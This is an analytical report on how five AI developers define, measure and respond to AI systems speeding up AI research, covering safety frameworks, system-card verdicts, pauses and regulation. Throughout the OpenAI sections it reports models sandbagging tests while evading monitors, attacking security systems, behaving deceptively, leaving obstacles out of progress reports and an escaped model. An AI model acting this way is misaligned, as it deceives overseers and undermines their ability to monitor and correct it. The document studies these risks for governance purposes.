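Outsiders have almost nothing to check the forecast against. Anthropic did not name the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them or give a date. Its redactions also prevented METR from sharing some evidence, including forecasts for future models. Keeping such details from other developers makes sense to anyone who fears a race.

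It is also unclear what the determination triggered. Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Read literally, the requirement for outside review applies only to a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has not said that any existing model has. The promise to delay also covers a model that Anthropic will develop "imminently", but it applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The next regular risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

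### Amodei's case for a slower pace

While these documents were coming out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was campaigning for the whole industry to slow down. He was among the 1,134 people who had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" when it was published on July 28, according to *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). The letter warned that AI might advance faster than people could understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

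In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Less than a month earlier, Anthropic's public risk report had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. The two statements are compatible, since a speed-up of 1.9 would be drastic and still below the threshold. But someone who had read only the risk report would hardly have expected the company's chief executive to call for a slowdown so soon.

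*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) developed the call into principles for legislation in November. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

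The waiting period bears most directly on runaway progress because it sets a minimum time between generations. If a new generation takes a year to build, a 90-day wait makes the cycle about 25% longer. If AI had cut the build time to one month, the same wait would make the cycle four times as long. By Ord's argument, such a minimum would rule out growth to infinity and limit how sharply progress could accelerate. The effect would depend on how "much stronger" is defined, since a developer could otherwise avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

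### The plan Anthropic described to investors

Anthropic's prospectus for investors has a different emphasis. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Mowshowitz concludes that the company will host embedded evaluators even if others don't, but will adopt the rest of Amodei's programme only if the whole industry does. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in the prospectus.

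Anthropic did warn investors that it "may lose visibility" into some of its own processes as Claude speeds up AI development, until no person or group could easily understand and control them. The planned logging of all critical AI development is meant to prevent this. However, people would depend on AI to read the logs, so the safeguard works only if they can trust that AI.

Critics see Anthropic as profiting from a race it says is dangerous. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* stresses that Anthropic first dropped its promise to pause, then raised money, filed to go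 public and warned that AI might be getting too dangerous to keep building.

Anthropic's position is at least coherent. Since February, its policy has said that the company won't follow the strictest precautions alone, and Amodei is asking for rules that would apply to everyone. Legislation that lets a government block training also goes well beyond self-regulation. A company can consistently want limits on all developers and still keep pace with its competitors until those limits exist. But Anthropic can't fairly present its current policy as equivalent to its 2023 promise, which applied regardless of what competitors did.

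The argument against slowing alone is also stronger for long delays than for short ones. Competitors would pass Anthropic and keep advancing the frontier if it stopped for a year, but if it were two months ahead and stopped for two months, it would slow the frontier without falling behind. The policy is consistent with this reasoning in principle, since it requires Anthropic to use up any clear lead over its competitors to improve safety. But Anthropic decides whether it has such a lead, and the prospectus gives it a strong financial reason to conclude that it doesn't.

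Few people could overrule that judgment. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models pose similar risks. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust can choose a majority of the board, while the founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz observed that the Trust had not used its power to request an outside review. METR conducted its review under a separate agreement with the company.

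## OpenAI: public statements compared with its safety framework

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, still requires it to halt development if a model becomes dangerous enough. Anthropic gave up a rule of this kind in February. OpenAI published the framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a lower threshold called High and an upper one called Critical. The thresholds for AI self-improvement are given below.

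| Threshold | Definition | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| Critical | Either the model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or OpenAI makes a generation of progress (such as from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

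OpenAI equates the Critical level with recursive self-improvement, which it defines here as fully automated AI research. This is one of the narrower meanings of the term.

A model could reach High without speeding up research very much. Suppose it doubled the research workforce, which is a generous assumption because the definition requires only an engineer's assistant. By Greenblatt's formula, twice the labour on the same chips makes research about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46). The second test for Critical requires progress at five times the old pace. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a generation of progress also depends on more chips, but the framework has no threshold in the wide gap between them. METR's central estimate for Anthropic, a doubling, would fall in that gap.

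Cotra's reasoning about Anthropic shows that AI progress is far from becoming five times as fast. If software used to supply half of all progress and the supply of chips keeps growing at its old rate, software would have to improve nine times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments also matter equally to software progress, researchers would need to be 81 times as productive. AI could be doing nearly all of OpenAI's research well before progress reached that pace.

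The speed test can also be met only after progress has been faster for several months. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would make progress equal to 15 months at its 2024 pace before it met the condition. The other test, a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning, but the framework doesn't explain how to recognise one. The speed test has one advantage over Anthropic's threshold, which is that OpenAI doesn't have to work out how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

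The halt ends when OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate. The critical post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* also points to a clause that lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than that developer and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions would stop OpenAI from simply copying its least careful competitor, but outsiders could easily check only whether it had announced the change.

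In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for complying with Californian and European rules. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond current legal requirements.

### The verdicts in the system cards

OpenAI reports in each model's system card whether the model has reached a threshold. These verdicts changed quickly across the cards from July, September and November 2026.

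| Model | Date of card | AI self-improvement | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | Below High | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Below High | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17 | Below High | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | High | Critical |

OpenAI has replaced most of its self-improvement tests. In December 2025, it tested GPT-5.2-Codex on code changes from its own staff, machine-learning competitions, ten papers from PaperBench and questions about problems that had held up its research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a new set of tests, and none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold. OpenAI later explained that one older test had become too easy and that some of the research questions could not be solved under test conditions.

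OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the new tests in detail. In the one closest to everyday research, the model has to find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to resolve. Six of the tasks involve rediscovering misbehaving models or faulty training environments without a hint about what to look for. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41), below OpenAI's "indicative threshold" for High.

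The score is imprecise because it is based on so few bugs. If those bugs are a fair sample of the ones OpenAI's researchers encounter, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 88%. If a later model fixed three or four more, it would be hard to tell whether it was better at debugging.

In another test, the model gets one chip and tries to speed up the training of a small language model. Its score is the percentage of the original training time that it removes. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training 3.6 times as fast. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that the task does not show that a model could design and run training at frontier scale.

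The remaining tests cover kernels for OpenAI's own hardware, 72 machine-learning competition problems, and post-training. In the post-training test, the model has five hours and one chip to improve a small open model, and it gets full marks if the result matches the version people already tuned. Another AI model checks for cheating and gives a zero if it finds any.

These are reasonable tests of an engineer's assistant. They are much weaker evidence of whether a model could choose research questions, because OpenAI has already chosen the problem and each result can be checked. This limitation matters for the Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes tests for Critical in its sections on biology and cybersecurity, but its section on self-improvement has only tests for High and "additional informational assessments". OpenAI therefore has a rule for halting at Critical self-improvement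 but no published set of tests designed to detect it.

Test scores may also understate what a model can do. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on tests on purpose, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it. This doesn't mean that it held back on the self-improvement tests, where nobody told it to, but a "below High" verdict is reliable only to the extent that there is good evidence the model was trying.

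OpenAI did conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praises the company for admitting this instead of dodging the question. OpenAI calls it the first model at that level to be deployed externally, which doesn't rule out that an unreleased model reached High earlier. The November card also has a section on how self-improvement could cause harm, while the corresponding part of the September card covered only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

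### How OpenAI describes its own research

OpenAI's announcements have often sounded more dramatic than these verdicts. In February 2026, the company introduced GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Landymore, in *Creation Myth*, wrote that this was "not quite" recursive self-improvement. OpenAI explained that its staff had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Such engineering help is compatible with a rating below High.

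Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that by September, OpenAI's researchers were using coding agents to write code and run experiments, often several at once. People still set the priorities, judged the results and decided whether to develop or deploy a system. Fortune (2026) reported that month that OpenAI considered its research-intern goal met. By OpenAI's definition, such an intern only has to handle clearly specified research tasks under human direction. This account fits well with one model being rated below High in September and another being rated High in November, since an intern should be less useful than a mid-career engineer.

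The account is much less helpful for judging how close OpenAI is to Critical. It showed that every category of research activity had increased since the start of the year, but more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, and neither did more code at Anthropic. The framework's speed test depends on how long OpenAI takes to produce a generation of progress. If OpenAI adopted Ord's suggestion and reported its generation times, outsiders could start to check this.

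### The goal and the call for caution

According to Fortune, the automated AI researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028 would choose its own questions and run experiments with less supervision. It wouldn't have to be superhuman, so OpenAI could reach the goal without reaching Critical. But a system that did the same work better than the best human scientists would meet the first test for Critical, the level at which OpenAI's own framework requires it to halt. The goal is very close to that level, and OpenAI has no obvious reason to stop just short of it.

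OpenAI has acknowledged the danger. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to systems capable of recursive self-improvement, and proposed that frontier developers agree on shared safety principles. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in the 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*. In OpenAI's summary, his view is that the rapid rise of machine intelligence, including the potential for recursive self-improvement, calls for "extreme caution".

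In the same policy statement, OpenAI says it wants to respond by working with other frontier developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. It also wants to argue for compatible international rules on measuring capabilities, keeping people in control, and deciding when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports "pacing the frontier" through joint action by developers and government measures to monitor and coordinate them. It contains detailed proposals on cybersecurity but says that those on pacing will come "soon".

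OpenAI has been less specific than Amodei, who has suggested how long developers should wait between generations. A voluntary standard would also need an agreed measure of when to slow down. OpenAI's existing measure is a poor candidate because developers using it would slow down very late, after sustaining a fivefold pace for months.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, is more concrete about what should happen inside a company. OpenAI argues that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. Ideally they would do this with a safety case, a structured argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring surprises. The rule would apply to every generation of models, so it could catch problems in the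 wide gap between High and Critical. The documentation and review would also add time to each generation's development.

### What OpenAI did when Astra reached Critical

OpenAI has never declared a model Critical for self-improvement, but it has declared one Critical for cybersecurity, where the framework also calls for a halt. That case is the best available evidence of how the company would apply the rule to self-improvement.

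On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements but continued other work on the model.

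OpenAI was already dealing with the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which now used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. If the monitors reported that a model had probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

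The large run restarted on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical but concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The evidence included a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning.

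To its credit, OpenAI delayed valuable work, accepted a substantial running cost and made the warning public before it was sure. Holding back the largest training run is also the kind of measure that would interrupt a self-improvement loop. But the halt was partial and fairly short. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI left the Critical safeguards unspecified and said it expected to update the text before any model reached that level. Instead, it worked out the safeguards while Astra was held up for lack of them, then judged for itself that they were good enough.

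The same approach would be much harder to use for self-improvement. OpenAI could release Astra while restricting its most dangerous uses, by training it to refuse harmful requests and giving only selected testers access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities. With a model that can automate AI research, the dangerous use is OpenAI's own research. Restricting customers would not slow self-improvement, so OpenAI would have to limit its own use of its best research tool while competitors kept using theirs.

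It is also unclear what would justify resuming after a halt prompted by AI self-improvement. OpenAI would have to show that people could still understand and control research that AI did much faster than they could. There is no accepted test for that, whereas a developer can test whether a model attacks systems that it should leave alone.

### The model OpenAI shelved

Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had planned to release the model in October, but its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

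OpenAI abandoned the model instead of adding safeguards until it could ship, which is better evidence than the Astra delay that safety results can override a release plan. The decision has less to do with the self-improvement threshold, because the problem was how the model behaved, and OpenAI could have decided the same about a model that was no use for research.

Cancelling a model's release also doesn't necessarily prevent it from contributing to AI self-improvement, since the company can still use it internally. As a safeguard, OpenAI has since Astra required its models to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before most staff can use them as coding agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, again lists alignment tests and close monitoring as its protections for internal use. But the reports about GPT-6.1 Astra concern its release, and it is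 unclear from them whether OpenAI's researchers kept using it.

GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These weaknesses matter because it is the first released model that OpenAI considers good enough to serve as every researcher's engineering assistant, and an assistant that leaves out obstacles can mislead the people who decide what to try next.

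Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's extra monitoring and alignment checks are worth something but would not be enough when it mattered most, and he sees no sign of a plan to fix the monitoring problem. OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra card that it relies mainly on alignment, with monitoring as a second layer, and that it needs ways to check models that don't depend on reading their reasoning. It also says the evasion appeared mostly when its testers told the model to evade monitoring. That is a fair reply about today's models, but it would be less reassuring about a model with its own goals, which would have a reason to evade monitoring without being told to.

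### Who decides, and by which rules

Accounts differ on who at OpenAI is responsible for these judgments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. A named leader for self-improvement is useful, but in both accounts the work is divided by subject, and self-improvement affects all the other risks.

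In August, OpenAI said that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that one reason was that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. By Pachocki's account, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that applies its strictest rules only after a model crosses a threshold can fail if the company underestimates the model.

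The new version does not seem to have taken effect yet. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its safety documentation, and the November system card still used the old version's categories and levels. OpenAI has introduced stricter practices for monitoring, isolation and alignment testing, but none of them changes the definition of Critical self-improvement. OpenAI could use the revision to add a threshold between High and Critical, and to publish the tests it would use to decide when to stop.

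## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the five companies compared

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, also defines two thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but it attaches no numbers to them. A model reaches the acceleration level once Google has used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

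Nobody outside Google can tell how large a speedup "substantially" means. A doubling of the pace, like METR's central estimate for Anthropic, would presumably count, but a rise of 30% might not. Google also has to wait until progress has sped up, whereas Anthropic could declare its threshold met partly because of what it expected from future models. For early warning, Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its levels, which should catch a model that might cross a level before the next full assessment.

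Google's automation level is harder to reach than Anthropic's equivalent, which allows the AI systems to cost up to five times as much as the staff they could replace. If the cost of running a system of a given ability falls threefold a year, a system that only just met Anthropic's test would meet Google's about 18 months later. Expensive AI systems could still transform research in the meantime, since a company can copy them and run them day and night.

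For most dangers, Google tests conservatively because attackers may work harder to draw out a model's abilities than its own testers did. It doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so for these two levels it may also use its own record of how much AI has sped up its work. That record can show things a scored test misses, but outsiders can't inspect it.

### What Google's levels trigger

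Google recommends security level 3 for models at the acceleration level and level 4 for models at the automation level. The scale comes from RAND, a research organisation. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, and level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable states. Google accepts the lower standard for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so a thief who took only the model would gain less. If the stolen model could automate research, a thief with enough chips could soon build something much more powerful.

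Google DeepMind can also use weaker security than it recommends if it judges the weaker security adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models no better. If every developer used this rule, none would have to improve its security before the others did.

An internal governance body must accept a safety case before Google releases a model that has reached either level or puts it to high-risk internal use. Google gives automating machine-learning research as an example of such use. The internal-use requirement is a strength because it covers the use of a new model to develop the next one. But Google can continue developing the model itself with adequate security and no safety case, and it has no equivalent of the halt that OpenAI promises at its Critical level.

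The timing is also weaker, because although Google tests models at various points in development, the only fixed deadline for a full assessment is a new model's first external release. If Google used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and each new generation of AI took three months to build, the model could help build its successor from start to finish before the full assessment was due.

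In April, Google added a lower level that might give an earlier warning. It covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Google then reassesses the risk periodically and, if internal use looks too dangerous, adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. Five months earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory.

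An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new lower levels but calls the governance section thin and objects to the reliance on internal judgment. The governance section is a single paragraph and doesn't name the body that decides. If a model at one of the critical levels poses a serious and unmitigated risk to the public, Google "aims" to tell the appropriate authorities but doesn't promise to tell anyone else.

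### What Google found in Gemini 4

Google DeepMind's latest assessment, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although AI was automating some components of the work with people still involved. These findings imply that Google had reached neither of its two levels.

The findings are compatible with very wide use of AI. Chan and colleagues quote Google as reporting that its staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. Google's findings are harder to compare with METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled by the same month. METR mainly measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, while Google asked whether its research process had accelerated from start to finish. Google may also be getting less out of AI than Anthropic does. METR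 assessed only Anthropic, so it did not produce an outside figure to compare with Google's own. The Argon report has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, but none for AI research.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has been more cautious about RSI than some rivals. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said it remained to be seen whether the self-improvement loop could close without a human in it. He expected programming and mathematics to be easier to automate than the natural sciences. He also said a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would require coordination.

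### Meta and xAI

Publishing a safety framework had become common by 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with one, but it was still uncommon for a framework to cover AI research. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers only cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Meta promised not to release a model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe in either field, and to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one. A model that automated Meta's own research would trigger neither promise unless it was also dangerous in one of those fields.

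In July 2025, five months after Meta published a framework with no threshold for self-improvement, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in the essay *Personal Superintelligence* that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement slow but undeniable. According to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Meta has since published a Safety & Preparedness Report on its Muse Spark model, so the framework may no longer describe everything the company does.

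In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (December 2025), Meta researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue against making self-improvement the goal, calling it dangerous and possibly slow to achieve. They want developers to train AI systems specifically to do research with people, from choosing ideas to running experiments, and to measure how well the systems do this. They expect this "co-improvement" to be faster and safer because people would contribute what the AI lacks and keep steering the work.

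The claim that keeping people involved speeds up research is plausible for today's systems. A researcher who checked on the agents in the NeurIPS experiment on the first day might have stopped them from dropping their ideas too soon. The claim gets weaker as AI judgment improves. Once people are the slowest part of the process, a company that keeps them involved will fall behind one that doesn't, and the paper offers no way to remove that pressure. Weston and Foerster also want AI research to go faster, so success would not give governments more time to respond.

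xAI's published tests are similar in scope to Meta's promises. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) assesses malicious use and loss of control. Under the company's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, it also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and harmful manipulation. AI research is not among these categories. An earlier xAI framework, from August 2025, addressed loss of control partly through a test of honesty, and allowed deployment only if the model lied less than half the time. A model could easily meet that standard and still be able to automate research.

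Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity", using the word in the futurist's sense. Someone who believes that has a strong reason to measure how much AI contributes to AI research, but xAI's published tests don't cover it.

### The five companies side by side

The table compares what each company has published about AI that automates or accelerates AI research. The Meta column describes the February 2025 framework, and the xAI column describes what the company reported testing in April 2026.

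| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI could replace all research staff, or doubles the pace of progress | High: an engineer's assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman researcher, or five times the 2024 pace | AI substantially accelerates progress, or could replace any research team | None | None listed |
| How the company measures it | Pace of progress, forecasts and tests | Tests for High, time per generation for Critical | Tests and its own record of progress | Not applicable | Not applicable |
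| What it triggers | Safety and security projects, outside review in some cases, delay in two situations | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to development | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use | Nothing | Nothing listed |
| Covers internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes, if high-risk | Not for AI research | Not listed for AI research |
| Who checks | Anthropic and METR, plus an independent reviewer in some cases | OpenAI, plus embedded outside assessors | Google, with outside experts where it sees fit | No check specific to AI research | None listed |
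| Declared met | Yes, in November 2026 | High: yes, in November 2026. Critical: no | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Company may change it alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI has the strictest response on paper, but it applies only at a very high threshold. Anthropic has a lower threshold, which it has already declared met, but the consequences are much milder. So none of the five sets of rules would require a company moving at twice its old pace to halt, unless it also had a superhuman AI researcher or was clearly ahead of its competitors.

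Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also make some of their precautions depend on what competitors do. Such a condition is reasonable for one company that doesn't want to put itself at a disadvantage, but because all three have one, the least careful competitor can weaken the precautions at all three.

Outside checks have improved recently. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. The four organisations may publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz calls them "somewhat embedded" in *AI #195* (2026). Anthropic can also require redactions, and METR's experience there showed how much evidence redactions can remove.

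### Which promises have legal force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about how well they follow the framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

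The law therefore makes a company keep its promises but lets the company decide what to promise. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also has an incentive to make vague promises, because the attorney general can enforce a precise promise much more easily than one that depends on the company's judgment.

An early dispute showed how much a framework's wording matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

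It's also uncertain how far SB 53 applies to the thresholds in the table. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack committed by AI without meaningful oversight, or a model that evades control. A fivefold speedup in research doesn't qualify on its own. Some companies also keep a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic has one for SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so a promise that appears only in the policy may not bind the company under this law.

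SB 53 does cover internal use. A company's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send California's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of this risk, normally every three months. If each generation of AI took one month, three generations could pass before a summary arrived.

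The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies can follow the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with it. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write and follow a framework, and to report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They must assess several risks, including loss of control, and the code lists AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI as one possible source of that risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

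The Act mainly applies to models that a company places on the European market. A model that a developer uses for its own research may never meet that condition, or may meet it only after months of internal use. Signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, but the main report is due around the time the model is released, and by then it may already have helped to build the next one.

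Chan and colleagues find that existing mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators companies must report. Under California's law, for example, a company could send its summary on time without disclosing how much of its research AI does or how fast its algorithms are improving. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a January 2026 paper that Chan and colleagues cite, Kwon and Casper write that a one-off assessment can miss how internal systems keep changing.

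### What Chan and colleagues propose

The paper has 22 authors, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic, but none listed as working at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. It recommends that governments start by getting better information. Companies would report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors, including the share of research contributions that come from AI, the pace of algorithmic progress and any incidents with internal systems. They would also say how they divide research spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers.

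The spending figures would be especially useful because they could help settle the dispute between Cotra and Tadepalli over Anthropic's acceleration. Publishing them would also reveal little about how to train a better model. Governments could go further and require outside evaluation before a company uses a model internally, or place supervisors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with resident inspectors at power plants.

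Chan and colleagues also suggest ways to control the pace of AI development, because reporting alone doesn't slow it. Governments could limit how much capabilities may rise within a given period, or let research continue only if adequate safety measures are in place. They could work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular research jobs, and require companies to run some automated researchers on networks with no outside connection. Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

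Anyone using a pause button for data centres would have to distinguish research from ordinary business. An AI agent writing code for a customer and one improving the next model may run on the same chips and look similar from outside. Inspectors would probably need access to the company's records as well as its buildings, which is one more reason to set up reporting first.

Other proposals are meant to prepare countries for an explosion that might happen anyway. They could share information about incidents, negotiate agreements and rehearse a crisis in war games, so that a rival's sudden progress is less likely to provoke an attack. At home, governments could write emergency plans, fund medical defences against engineered diseases and require their AI systems to follow the law. Much of this would be worthwhile even if AI progress stayed steady. It also has to start early, because legal safeguards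 can take years to establish and an explosion might take only months.

### The calls to slow down

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed the July open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which calls for governments to have tools to pace automated AI development. This is a more modest request than a pause, because it leaves open when governments should use those tools to slow development.

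Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had backed Amodei's September call for a slower pace. The heads of four of the five frontier developers therefore supported a slowdown. Neither Hassabis's company nor Musk's has declared that any threshold for AI research has been met.

On September 19 the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) ran a headline calling the "AI slowdown" empty talk once again, and noted that none of the three leading companies had stopped as RSI approached. The complaint is fair if the companies' statements about slowing down are read as promises, but Amodei was asking for joint action, and OpenAI had paused some training that summer for security reasons. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* (2026) that Amodei's second essay lists steps Anthropic has taken alone, as well as a five-part plan for legislation.

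David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. That risk is real, because testing and paperwork cost a small company more relative to its size. Applying the rules only to models at the frontier of AI research would reduce the risk, since the leading companies would bear the burden. Their support is still little evidence of whether the rules are good, and companies shouldn't decide alone which models count as the frontier.

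Competition from abroad is a harder problem. The best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If American developers waited 90 days between generations and everyone else carried on as before, a single wait could cut that lead to about one month. The loss would be smaller if followers depend heavily on copying the leaders, because they would have less to copy. But it would recur with every generation, so a rule that bound only American companies could probably achieve one or two short delays. A lasting slowdown would need China's agreement and a way to verify that both sides were complying.
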